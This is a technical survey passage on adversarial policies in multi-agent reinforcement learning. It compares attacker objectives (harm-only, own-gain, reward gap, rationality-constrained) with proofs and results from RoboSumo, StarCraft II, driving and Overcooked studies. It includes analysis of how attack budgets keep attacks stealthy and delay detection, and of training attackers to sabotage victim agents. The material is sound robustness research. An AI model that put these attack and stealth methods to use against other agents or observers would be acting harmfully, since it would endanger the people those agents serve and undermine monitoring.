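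The closest recent counterpart to a trained adversarial policy is a buyer from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain by reinforcement learning. Against a seller that begged for a better price, it earned an average reward of 0.70, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.38 with high reasoning and 0.35 without reasoning. The trained buyer closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 without reasoning (77% compared with 86%), but it earned twice as much because it took far more from the deals it closed. When a deal failed, the seller also lost the sale.

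## The view that the attacker seeks only to harm the victim

Unlike most of those bargaining attackers, which needed the victim to agree to a deal, a harm-only attacker needs nothing from the victim because it only tries to minimize the victim's value $U_V$.

One reason to test against an attacker that seeks only to harm the victim is that the developer doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. Testing against a self-interested opponent requires such a guess, and, as the four-action game showed, a small error in it can hide a large amount of harm. Someone outside the game may also be paying the attacker, in which case the game's rewards are a poor guide to its motives.

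A guarantee against the worst attacker also covers all the others. Whatever another attacker wants, it has to play some policy $\pi_A$, and for any victim policy $\pi_V$

$$U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V) \;\ge\; \min_{\pi_A'} U_V(\pi_A', \pi_V)$$

The reverse does not hold. The victim that always plays L earns 4 against the own-gain attacker and −3 against the harm-only one.

In practice, the guarantee depends on how close training comes to finding the victim's minimum payoff. Training can fall far short, as when Guo and colleagues' harm-only attackers in StarCraft II failed to win or draw a single game. A victim that withstands one harm-only attacker may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

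### The security level

Game theorists have a standard measure of how well a player can protect itself. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, define a player's maxmin strategy as the one with the best worst-case payoff, on the assumption that everyone else does whatever hurts that player most. The payoff that this strategy guarantees is the player's security level. For the victim it is

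$$v_V = \max_{\pi_V} \min_{\pi_A} U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V)$$

The victim commits to a policy and the attacker then responds to it, as happens when an attacker trains against a fixed victim.

The attacker's reward does not appear in the formula, so the victim's payoff from cooperation sets no lower bound on what it gets under attack. In a finite game, the minimax theorem applied to the victim's reward alone implies that the attacker has a policy that limits every victim to at most $v_V$. Against a perfect harm-only attacker, a victim that plays its maxmin strategy therefore gets exactly $v_V$, regardless of what it earned with a partner, and a victim that plays any other strategy may get less.

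In the four-action game, let $q$ be the probability that the victim plays L. The victim's expected payoff is $2 + 2q$ against Share, $2 - 2q$ against Squeeze, $1 - 3q$ against Spoil and −3 against Wreck. Wreck gives the victim the lowest payoff for every $q$, so the security level is −3, seven below the cooperative payoff of 4. Every victim policy has this same worst case, so the worst-case test doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

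Without Wreck, the test becomes informative. Spoil is then the most harmful action for every $q$, and the victim does best against it by always playing R, which guarantees 1. A victim that always plays L gets −2, three below its security level. The drawback of R is that it earns only 2 from a partner who plays Share.

### An attacker with partial control

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, applies the view that the attacker seeks only to harm the victim to any pair of agents, whether they start out as partners, rivals or something in between. Once an attacker controls one agent, the paper models the contest between attacker and victim as a zero-sum game, "regardless of the initial relationship between the two agents". It describes this as the standard objective in earlier work, including that of Guo and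 colleagues, although Guo and colleagues also reward the attacker for its own gains.

Their main addition is an attacker that doesn't have full control. They have in mind a hijack that meets resistance. The other player has a normal policy $\hat{\pi}_A$, and the attacker trains a second policy $\tilde{\pi}_A$. At every step, chance decides which of the two supplies the move. The attacker's move goes through with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the player behaves as usual:

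$$\pi_A(x \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{\pi}_A(x \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde{\pi}_A(x \mid s)$$

The attacker chooses $\tilde{\pi}_A$ to minimise the victim's value under this mixture. Liu and colleagues call $\epsilon$ the attack budget. At 0 there is no attack, and at 1 the attacker has the full control that Gleave and colleagues assumed. Any budget below 1 makes long manoeuvres unreliable. At 0.7, for example, the attacker controls ten moves in a row less than 3% of the time.

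Partial control also makes the worst-case test more useful. Suppose the other player in the four-action game normally plays Share, but a hijacker substitutes Wreck with probability $\epsilon$. The victim then averages $4 - 7\epsilon$ from L and $2 - 5\epsilon$ from R, so L is better whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1. If Wreck isn't available and the hijacker uses Spoil, the averages are $4 - 6\epsilon$ and $2 - \epsilon$, and L is better only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.4. Against Spoil, a developer should therefore keep the cooperative policy only if they expect interference to be rare.

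Liu and colleagues prove that the budget limits the damage. In any state, the mixture shifts the player's action probabilities by at most $\epsilon$, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. If the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, its value can then change by no more than

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up rewards over the game. The other arises because each altered move can lead to states the game would not otherwise have reached, and the effects accumulate. The victim's total reward cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is less than $(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the hijacker would have to control fewer than one move in 200. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

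The budget limits detectability in two ways. First, the frequencies with which the game visits each state change by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, summed over all states. That sum can't exceed 2 in any case, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is informative only for budgets below about 0.01. The second limit, on single steps, is much tighter. For a given state and victim action, the probabilities of the next state shift by at most $\epsilon$, however long the game lasts. An observer with a perfect model of the game could still pool many steps, so a small budget delays detection but doesn't prevent it.

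### Attack results in RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues tested the attack in RoboSumo, using robots with ant, bug or spider bodies. They trained each attacker for 20 million time steps with PPO. Their score adds the share of games the attacker won to half the share it drew, so 0.5 means that the two sides are even. Against a victim with no special defence, the results were:

| Attack budget | Attacker's score |
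|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 |

An attacker that controlled 30% of the moves did only slightly better than even, while one that controlled 70% achieved most of what an attacker with full control could.

To measure stealth, they compared an attacker with a budget of 0.2 to a full-control attacker that won equally often. The victim's observations stayed much closer to normal against the constrained attacker. This supports the idea that a lower budget produces less conspicuous behaviour, but the comparison is somewhat biased in the constrained attacker's favour. A full-control attacker that wins no more often than one controlling a fifth of the moves is probably far from its best, and its training did not reward it for looking normal.

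Liu and colleagues studied defences in RoboSumo and a simplified poker game, both of which are contests. Neither includes a partner that turns against the victim, the case where the harm-only aim differs most from the other aims. Liu and colleagues' formulas cover that case because they don't use the attacker's reward, but the experiments don't show how much damage a hijacked partner would do.

### Would an attacker crash its own car?

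The supplement to Guo and colleagues' paper quotes a reviewer who thought that minimising the victim's reward was a reasonable model of adversarial behaviour even in general-sum games, but unrealistic for many applications, because adversarial cars trained this way "would crash into the victim with no regards to their own safety". If no real driver would do that, a developer who trains a car to survive such attacks may be preparing for an opponent that doesn't exist. The car may also become worse at dealing with ordinary drivers, as the victim in the four-action game does when it gives up L for R.

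Economists have made the same complaint about worst-case reasoning in general. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, accepts such reasoning in zero-sum games but finds it far too pessimistic in other games, because the opponent may have to hurt himself to hurt the player. His example is a game in which two players can earn 100 each by cooperating. No single action guarantees either player more than 0, and randomising raises the guarantee only to about 4.8. But the opponent can deprive a cooperating player of the 100 only by giving up his own 100.

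Ismail proposes counting only those departures from an agreement that benefit the player who makes them. Under that rule, the cooperative outcome in his game secures 100 for each player. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), a later paper on the same rule, claims more broadly that players can always find an agreement that secures each of them at least their payoff in a given Nash equilibrium against such departures. In the four-action game, the attacker can't gain by departing from Share when the victim plays L, so the victim's secure payoff is 4 rather than −3, provided the attacker would never hurt itself.

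Some attackers would accept harm to themselves in order to harm the victim, or would not count it as harm. A hijacker who crashes a stolen car, for example, is not deterred by the damage, because the owner bears the loss. Guo and colleagues mention attackers who play "for fun or profit", and a spiteful player may regard the victim's loss as a reward. Ismail notes that his rule covers even "sadists", because it is based on whatever a player actually values. The dispute is therefore more about what attackers value than about whether they are rational.

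Outside payment can be analysed in the same way. Suppose that a sponsor pays the attacker $c$ for every unit of reward that the victim loses, so the attacker maximises $U_A - cU_V$. Against a victim that plays L in the four-action game, its best action depends on the rate:

| Payment per unit of harm | Attacker's best action | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Share | 4 |
| 0.25 to 1.5 | Squeeze | 0 |
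| 1.5 to 3 | Spoil | −2 |
| Above 3 | Wreck | −3 |

If the sponsor pays enough, even Wreck becomes profitable for the attacker, so an attacker that seeks only harm can exist. It is the limiting case of an attacker whose outside motive outweighs everything at stake in the game. At lower rates the attacker plays Squeeze or Spoil, and preparing for Wreck teaches the victim nothing about either. Lauffer and colleagues make a similar point about self-sabotage with a cooperative game in which one action holds the victim's payoff to −1 whatever the victim does.

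### Attackers with no stake in the contest

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers that share the victim's surroundings but take no side in its task. They suggest several motives for such an attack, including that a company might want a rival brand's self-driving cars to crash. A neutral attacker gets no reward from the contest, so training it to maximise its own reward would teach it nothing unless someone added the outside motive to that reward.

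These settings have more than two parties, but if everyone except the attackers follows a fixed policy, the others become part of the environment, as a single fixed victim does. Assuming that the attackers can't see the victim's reward, Peng and colleagues build a substitute from visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victim or delay to its task. At the end of a game, the attackers receive nothing if the victim has completed its task and a large reward if it has failed. The attackers see only part of their surroundings during play, so a neural network estimates how much each step contributed to the final reward. The network is trained to make its estimates add up to that reward.

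The tests used small StarCraft II battles and a driving simulator. In the battles, the neutral units could not harm the victim's army directly. The victim's success rate fell sharply in every task:

| Victim's task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one marine | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight marines | 95% | 8% |
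| Mixed army of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

The StarCraft results are more surprising than the driving results because the attackers had to harm the victims without fighting. The neutral units had moved at random during the victims' training, so the victims had not seen them act with purpose. In the driving environments, a car can ruin another's journey by getting in its way. The attackers controlled three of the eight vehicles on the highway and three of the six at the intersection, so even a very good driver might struggle to get past them.

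Peng and colleagues don't subtract the attackers' own losses in their substitute reward, but they do take some account of those losses. They bar the attackers from taking a direct part in the victim's task, partly because deliberately damaging other people's devices usually breaks the rules and could cause the attacker large losses.

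## The view that the attacker should maximise the gap between the two rewards

Harming an opponent often takes preparation, and a harm-only attacker gets no reward for preparing. In StarCraft II the two sides start in different corners of a large map, so an attacker has to gather resources, build an army and find the other base before it can do any damage. An own-gain attacker does get rewarded for gathering resources, but it can keep doing so in its own corner at no cost to the victim. Guo and colleagues therefore train the attacker on both goals at once. It maximises

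$$U_A(s) - U_V(s)$$

Three of the paper's four authors had presented the idea a year earlier at Black Hat, a security conference, in a talk called *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2020). They explained that an attacker trained on its own reward only gets better at collecting resources, while one trained on both rewards also learns to stop the victim from collecting them. The attacker gains as much from denying the victim a unit of reward as from collecting one itself. Their method also had a second component, which looked for the moments when the victim's choice depended most on the attacker and then picked the move that would change that choice most. The 2021 paper uses only the gap between the two rewards.

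Some attackers, such as a company that mainly wants to finish ahead of a rival, might care about the gap for its own sake. Guo and colleagues treat it as a means of winning, since they measure success mostly by how many games the attacker wins. The reviewer who objected to self-destructive cars also doubted that "adversarial" was the right name for this aim, because the attacker isn't directly opposed to the victim, and suggested "hostile" instead.

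### Estimating the victim's value from outside

The attacker can't see the victim's network, value function or observations, but Guo and colleagues assume that it sees the victim's reward at every step. If the real target's reward is hidden, they suggest training the attacker in a version of the game where the reward is visible, then using the finished policy on the target. To support this, they tested whether attacks carry over to a second agent in the same game. In StarCraft II, the strongest attacker avoided losing in 98% of games against the victim it trained against and in 92% against the second agent. In You Shall Not Pass, the figure fell from 89% to 60%.

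Knowing the victim's reward at each step isn't the same as knowing its value, which depends on everything that happens later. A player normally estimates its value with a network that reads its own observations, and the attacker doesn't have the victim's. The fixed victim removes this obstacle. Its choices are part of the attacker's surroundings, so the victim's expected future reward depends only on the state and on what the attacker does:

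$$Q_V(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_V + \gamma\, U_V(s') \mid s, x\right], \qquad U_V(s) = \sum_x \pi_A(x \mid s)\, Q_V(s,x)$$

The expectation averages over the victim's action and the next state, and the attacker samples both by playing. The attacker can therefore train a second network to predict the victim's future reward from its own observations. Those observations limit how accurate the prediction can be. For example, the attacker can't see the humanoid Sumo victim's memory.

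The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is for a player than that player's average in the same state. For the victim,

$$\mathrm{Adv}_V(s,x) = Q_V(s,x) - U_V(s)$$

and the attacker's advantage has the same form. Both refer to actions that the attacker takes. Suppose that the attacker in the four-action game plays Share half the time and Squeeze half the time against a victim that plays L. The victim averages 2 and the attacker 4.5. Squeeze has an advantage of −2 for the victim and −0.5 for the attacker, so moving towards Squeeze costs the attacker something but costs the victim more. If the attacker raises the share of Squeeze from 50% to 60%, its own average falls by 0.1, the victim's falls by 0.4 and the gap grows by 0.3.

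### Why the gap should never fall

An attacker learns in steps, each based on games it played with the previous version of its policy. If the new policy is too different, those games are a poor guide to how it will perform, and the step may make the attacker worse. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues addressed this problem for a single reward with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO. They proved a lower bound on the value of a new policy, which a learner can calculate from data about the old one. Guo and colleagues extend the argument to the difference between two rewards.

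They start with a lemma about the victim. If the attacker switches from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_A'$, the victim's value changes by

$$U_V^{\pi_A'}(s) - U_V^{\pi_A}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{Adv}_V(s_t, x_t)\right]$$

The advantages are those under the old policy, but the states and actions come from games played with the new one. The proof sums the victim's prediction errors over a game, as the proof of Bui and colleagues' bound does. Every old prediction except the first cancels, leaving what the victim earns under the new policy minus what the old value function predicted.

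The attacker can't use the lemma directly, because it hasn't yet played any games with the new policy. Guo and colleagues replace the exact expression with a surrogate that keeps the new action probabilities but assumes that the game visits each state as often as before:

$$L_V(\pi_A') = U_V^{\pi_A}(s) + \sum_{z} d(z) \sum_x \pi_A'(x \mid z)\, \mathrm{Adv}_V(z,x)$$

Here $d(z)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $z$ under the old policy. The surrogate is wrong to the extent that new moves lead to new situations, and the paper's theorem limits the error:

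$$U_V^{\pi_A'}(s) \le L_V(\pi_A') + C_2 D, \qquad C_2 = \frac{4\gamma \max |\mathrm{Adv}_V|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in any state.

The proof compares two games run side by side, one with each policy, arranged so that the attackers pick the same action as often as possible. Let $\beta$ be the largest chance that their actions differ in any state. Until they first differ, both games are in the same state and the surrogate has no error. The chance that they have differed before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\beta)^t$. If they have, the error at that step is at most $4\beta\max|\mathrm{Adv}_V|$, because a policy that rarely departs from the old one can't have an average advantage far from zero. The discounted errors therefore add up to at most $4\gamma\beta^2 \max|\mathrm{Adv}_V|/(1-\gamma)^2$, and $\beta^2$ is never larger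 than $D$.

For the attacker's own value, TRPO already provides a bound in the other direction, $U_A^{\pi_A'}(s) \ge L_A(\pi_A') - C_1 D$, where $C_1$ contains the attacker's largest advantage instead of the victim's. Subtracting the victim's upper bound from the attacker's lower bound gives

$$U_A^{\pi_A'}(s) - U_V^{\pi_A'}(s) \ge L_A(\pi_A') - L_V(\pi_A') - (C_1 + C_2) D$$

If the attacker keeps its old policy, $D$ is zero and the right-hand side equals the current gap. Maximising the right-hand side therefore gives a value at least as large as the current gap. The new policy's true gap is at least as large as that value, so the gap never falls from one update to the next.

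The guarantee applies only to the gap. An attacker that switches from Spoil to Squeeze against L widens the gap from 3 to 4 but raises the victim's reward from −2 to 0. Training can also stall at a policy that small changes don't improve, even if a very different policy would do much better.

The guarantee also requires very small steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1 for each player, $C_1 + C_2$ can reach 79,200. At that value, an update can raise the right-hand side only if it shifts less than about half a percentage point of probability in every state.

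### From the guarantee to the training loop

Guo and colleagues relax the method in the same way as TRPO and PPO. They first replace the penalty with a limit on the average divergence between the old and new policies. To reuse games from the old policy, they weight each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_A'(x_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_A(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that the new policy is one and a half times as likely to take that action. Finally, they drop the limit on divergence and clip the ratio instead, as PPO does. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\eta$ to $1+\eta$ with the nearest end of the range. Writing $\bar\rho_t$ for the clipped ratio, the final objective is

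$$\max_{\pi_A'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\bar\rho_t \mathrm{Adv}_A,\; \rho_t \mathrm{Adv}_A\big) - \min\big(\bar\rho_t \mathrm{Adv}_V,\; \rho_t \mathrm{Adv}_V\big)\right]$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current attacker plays a batch of games against the fixed victim and records both players' rewards.
2. Two value networks, one per player, read the attacker's observations. The algorithm estimates each player's advantage as the reward at that step, plus the discounted prediction for the next observation, minus the prediction for the current one.
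3. The algorithm updates the attacker's policy to increase the clipped objective.
4. It refits both value networks to the new games.

Because of the second network and the longer objective, training took about 1.4 times as long on average as it did for Gleave and colleagues' attack on the same 32-processor server. It took 20 hours instead of 16 for You Shall Not Pass, and 32 instead of 23 for Kick and Defend. The two attacks used the same settings, except that the new one adds a relative weight for the victim's term, which Guo and colleagues set to 1.

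### A sign error in the penalty

The bound above contains $C_1 + C_2$ because both surrogates can be wrong and the errors can add up. Guo and colleagues write $C_1 - C_2$ instead. They argue in a footnote in their supplement that this difference is positive because training maximises the attacker's lead over the victim. But $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on how much a single action can matter to each player, which has little to do with who is ahead.

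Suppose that the attacker can only choose between Share and Squeeze at each step of a long game, and plays each half the time against L. It earns 2.5 more than the victim per step on average. The attacker's largest advantage is 0.5 and the victim's is 2, so $C_1 - C_2$ is negative, and the penalty for changing the policy becomes a bonus. In a zero-sum game, the two players' advantages are opposites, so $C_1$ equals $C_2$ and the penalty as printed disappears, even though large policy changes are no safer there than in other games.

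Despite the error, the guarantee holds with $C_1 + C_2$. The error also doesn't affect training, since the constant drops out when the limit on divergence replaces the penalty.

### The missing brake

PPO discourages large policy changes by using the minimum of a clipped and an unclipped score. Consider an action with an advantage of 1 and a clip range of 0.2. Once the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the action, the clipped score stays at 1.2, so making the action more likely gains nothing. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the minimum is the unclipped score, so training can still correct it. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, an annotated implementation, explains that without clipping, a large change can make the policy collapse and not recover, because it then learns from games played by a bad policy.

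In Guo and colleagues' objective, the attacker's term works in this way, but the victim's term has a minus sign in front of the minimum. Subtracting a minimum is the same as adding the maximum of the negated scores, so the victim's term uses the less cautious score instead of the more cautious one. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the victim, so the attacker wants to use it more often. At a ratio of 1.5, the clipped score is −1.2 and the unclipped score is −1.5. The minimum is −1.5, and subtracting it adds 1.5 to the objective. Ordinary PPO would treat the harm as an advantage of +1 and add only 1.2.

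| Victim's advantage | Ratio | Printed objective | Ordinary PPO on the harm | Difference in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Keeps pushing the ratio up |
| +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | Keeps pushing the ratio down |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Doesn't correct a move the wrong way |
| +1 | 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Doesn't correct a move the wrong way |

In the first two rows, the policy has already moved far in the direction that hurts the victim, and the printed objective still increases if it moves further. In the last two rows, the policy has moved in the direction that helps the victim. The printed objective has zero gradient there, whereas PPO's objective would move the policy back.

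The attacker's own term is still clipped, which partly restrains the combined objective. In a zero-sum game, the two terms add up to $(\rho_t + \bar\rho_t)\,\mathrm{Adv}_A$. Beyond the clip range, the incentive to keep moving in a profitable direction halves, whereas in PPO it drops to zero. The combined objective has the same aim as PPO's in zero-sum games but produces different updates, although Guo and colleagues describe the two as equivalent.

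It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. The policy can drift only so far before the attacker plays new games and the ratios start again from 1, and Guo and colleagues report that their results varied less between runs than those of the older attack. Clipping would also limit policy changes properly if their released code reverses the sign of the victim's advantage first, so the effect on their experiments depends on how the code handles the sign. This matters most for their harm-only comparison, where the objective contains only the victim's term. If the code follows the printed formula, those attackers trained without an effective clipping limit, which may have contributed to their failure in StarCraft II.

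### One reward would do

The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values. The gap is therefore the value of a single reward:

$$U_A(s) - U_V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (R_A - R_V) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

An attacker can pursue the same aim by recording $R_A - R_V$ as its reward at each step and training on it with ordinary PPO. This needs only one value network, which removes the main cause of the extra running time, and PPO's limit on policy changes then applies to the whole reward. TRPO's original guarantee applies without a new lemma or theorem. The penalty in that guarantee can also be smaller, because the largest advantage for the combined reward can't exceed the sum of the two players' largest advantages. Guo and colleagues could also have obtained their theorem about the victim by applying TRPO's bound to the reward $-R_V$.

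Guo and colleagues don't report a run of PPO on $R_A - R_V$, the natural alternative to their method. They compared their method with PPO on the attacker's own reward, with the harm-only version, and with a version that subtracts a separate estimate of the victim's value without their bound. That last version performed much worse, and they concluded that the guarantee was essential. But without the missing run, we can't separate the benefit of maximising the gap from any benefit of the new algorithm.

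Separate networks make it possible to rescale each player's advantages separately, which a single reward doesn't allow. PPO programs often rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes as accepting some bias in exchange for much less noise. Doing this separately for each player would stop the player with the larger rewards from dominating the update. The attacker would then maximise a weighted gap, with weights that change from batch to batch.

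In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) also train a network to estimate the victim's value from outside, then use the network's internal activity to encourage the attacker to explore. In *Improving Adversarial Training for Two-Player Competitive Games via Episodic Reward Engineering*, Chen et al. (2025) store evaluations of earlier states, based on how they turned out, and add them to the attacker's rewards.

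### The part of the game that the gap leaves out

Any pair of rewards splits into a part that the players share and a part on which they are exactly opposed:

$$R_A = S + Z, \quad R_V = S - Z, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_A + R_V), \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_A - R_V)$$

The game can be split into a fully cooperative part, in which both players receive $S$, and a zero-sum part, in which the attacker receives $Z$ and the victim receives $-Z$. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai use this split in their theory of cooperation in strategic games. The gap between the two rewards is $2Z$, so an attacker that maximises it plays only the zero-sum part.

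In the four-action game, the split looks like this, with $S$ first and $Z$ second in each cell:

| Attacker's action | Victim plays L | Victim plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4.5, 0.5 | 1, −1 |
| Squeeze | 2, 2 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Spoil | −0.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| Wreck | −2.5, 0.5 | −2.5, 0.5 |

The gap attacker chooses Squeeze against L based only on the second numbers. But the victim was trained to maximise $S - Z$, so a policy that does badly in the zero-sum part may have accepted a lower reward there to gain more from the shared part.

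One argument for maximising the gap is that an attacker that aims only to harm the victim would crash its own car. Leaving out $S$ weakens this argument. If a crash lowers each car's reward by 100, the gap doesn't change, so an attacker maximising the gap has no reason to avoid the crash either. If the crash lowers the attacker's reward by 100 and the victim's by 120, that attacker prefers to crash. Maximising the gap discourages the attacker only from losses larger than the victim's. The aim works better in StarCraft II because an attacker that builds up its own economy also increases its lead.

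The gap also depends on the units of each player's reward. In the four-action game, doubling all the victim's rewards doesn't change how the victim should play, but it makes the attacker switch from Squeeze to Spoil, just as a sponsor's payment of 2 per unit of harm would. When the two rewards measure different things, such as money for one player and delivery time for the other, the gap is meaningless until someone chooses an exchange rate.

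Guo and colleagues tested this choice indirectly by varying the weight on the victim's term between 1 and 4. In the four-action game, increasing the weight over that range would move the attacker from Squeeze to Spoil and then to Wreck. In the games they tested, varying the weight made only a minor difference to how strong the attacks were and how well they carried over to other agents. Since the weight doesn't affect the best policy in a zero-sum game, this result suggests that the players in these games have few shared interests that affect how an attacker should play.

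### How close the tested games are to zero-sum

The rules of the games point the same way. Bansal and colleagues designed the robot contests as tasks "with competing goals", and the shared part comes mostly from draw penalties and from rewards for good form. Splitting the end-of-game scores in Guo and colleagues' supplement shows how much the players share in each result:

| Result | Attacker | Victim | Shared part $S$ | Opposed part $Z$ |
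|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo: attacker wins | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sumo: draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| You Shall Not Pass: attacker stops the runner and stays standing | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: attacker stops the runner but falls | 0 | −1,000 | −500 | 500 |
| You Shall Not Pass: runner finishes | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Kick and Defend: attacker saves the shot and earns the bonus for good form | 1,500 | −1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
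| Kick and Defend: attacker leaves the goalkeeper's area | −1,000 | 0 | −500 | −500 |

Even a mild departure from zero-sum, such as the draw penalty in Sumo, can change what an attacker learns. Maximising the gap between the two rewards cancels the penalty and puts a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss, so an attacker that draws every game scores as well as one that wins half and loses half. This is consistent with the many draws in ant Sumo.

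Under the original scoring of You Shall Not Pass, an attacker maximising its own reward had reason to stay standing, but one maximising the gap would lie down. The average gap is +580 for the fallen blocker of Gleave and colleagues and −120 for an ordinary blocker that stays standing whenever it wins.

Intermediate rewards add to the shared part when both sides earn them. If two StarCraft players collect equal amounts in their own corners, the gap stays at zero, so neither gets credit for collecting. If one collects more, half of the difference counts as shared and half as opposed.

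None of the five games gives the players a substantial reason to cooperate, and Guo and colleagues describe such games as competitive as well as general-sum. Maximising the gap would have quite different effects in the ultimatum bargaining game of Wang and colleagues, where a deal creates a surplus of 40 and a refusal leaves both players with nothing. An attacker maximising its own reward should accept any positive share in a final offer, but one maximising the gap would refuse 19 because the victim would get 21.

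## The view that harm should be limited to rational behaviour

A bargainer that refuses 19 units to stop the victim from getting 21 gives up its own reward to meet its training objective. Lauffer and colleagues set out to prevent this kind of self-sabotage. The problem is worst when the players share a single reward, because an attacker trained only to do harm then refuses to cooperate or blocks the task.

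One of Lauffer and colleagues' test games is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, fill a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. In a layout called Cramped Room, an attacker that aimed only to hurt the victim, its fellow cook, stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the victim couldn't serve anything. The victim can do little about this, so it learns nothing from the attack. Their method keeps the aim of hurting the victim but allows the attacker only policies that would serve its own interest with at least one possible partner.

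### Sabotage between partners

Researchers had already met the problem when training varied sets of cooperative agents. One approach trains several pairs so that each agent scores well with its own partner and badly with agents from other pairs. The low scores should come from incompatible conventions, like driving on different sides of the road. But an agent can also get a low score by recognising a stranger and sabotaging the game. Partners may develop a "handshake", an early signal that tells them to cooperate, and sabotage games with anyone who doesn't give it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced a method called CoMeDi to prevent this. During training, it mixes situations from games with partners and games with strangers, so that agents find it harder to tell which they are playing with.

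Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding this information isn't enough, and give a one-step game in which there is nothing to recognise. Both players receive the number shown:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

One pair of players plays A with C, and another plays B with F. Each pair scores 1 with its own partners and 0 with the other pair's. If the first pair switches to A with D and the second to B with E, those scores become 0.9 and −1. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, and E is worse than F. Yet if training subtracts a quarter of the score with the other pair's partners, the weight that Lauffer and colleagues use, it favours the switch, because each pair loses 0.1 with its own partners and gains 0.25 from scoring lower with the other pair's.

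Sabotage also seems to have caused nearly all of the apparent incompatibility in Cramped Room. Agents trained with CoMeDi scored 220 with their own partners but 2 with others, because they blocked the plate dispenser. Agents that Lauffer and colleagues trained for diversity under their own constraint scored 240 with both.

### The constraint in a small game

Another cooperative game shows what the constraint does to an attack. Both players again receive the number in the cell.

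| Victim's action | Attacker plays C | Attacker plays D | Attacker plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A harm-only attacker always plays E. The victim gets −1 from either action, so it has no reason to change.

The constraint rules out E. If the victim chooses A with probability $p$, the attacker earns $p$ from C, $1-p$ from D and −1 from E, so E is never its best choice. D is a best response whenever $p$ is at most 1/2, so the constraint allows it. Against a victim that always plays A, the constrained attacker plays D, and the victim gets 0. This time the victim could have done better by playing B, which would have earned it 1. If the victim also keeps learning, the only equilibrium has it choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees it 0.5 against C and D.

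For a fixed victim, the general rule is

$$\min_{\pi_A} U_V(\pi_A, \pi_V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_A \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_V') \text{ for some } \pi_V'$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_V')$ is the set of the attacker's best responses to $\pi_V'$. The hypothetical partner $\pi_V'$ can be any policy that the rules allow in the victim's position, however unlike the actual victim it is.

### Training the attacker through a manipulator

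It isn't feasible to check every possible partner to see whether an attacker's policy is a best response to one of them, so Lauffer and colleagues train a suitable partner alongside the attacker. Their algorithm is called rational policy gradient. The attacker, which they call a base agent, trains only to increase its own reward, in a separate copy of the game where a second policy, called the manipulator, takes the victim's place. The manipulator is trained to lower the real victim's reward, but it never plays with the victim and can affect that reward only by changing what the attacker learns to respond to.

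Write $\theta$ for the attacker's parameters and $\phi$ for the manipulator's. Each update has four steps:

1. A temporary copy of the attacker plays against the manipulator and takes a learning step towards higher reward for itself, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha_1 \nabla_\theta U_A(\theta, \phi)$. It may take several such steps, to look further ahead.
2. The updated copy plays against the real victim.
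3. The manipulator changes in whatever direction would have made the copy's learning more harmful to the victim, $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha_2 \nabla_\phi U_V(\theta', \pi_V)$.
4. The actual attacker takes one ordinary learning step against the new manipulator.

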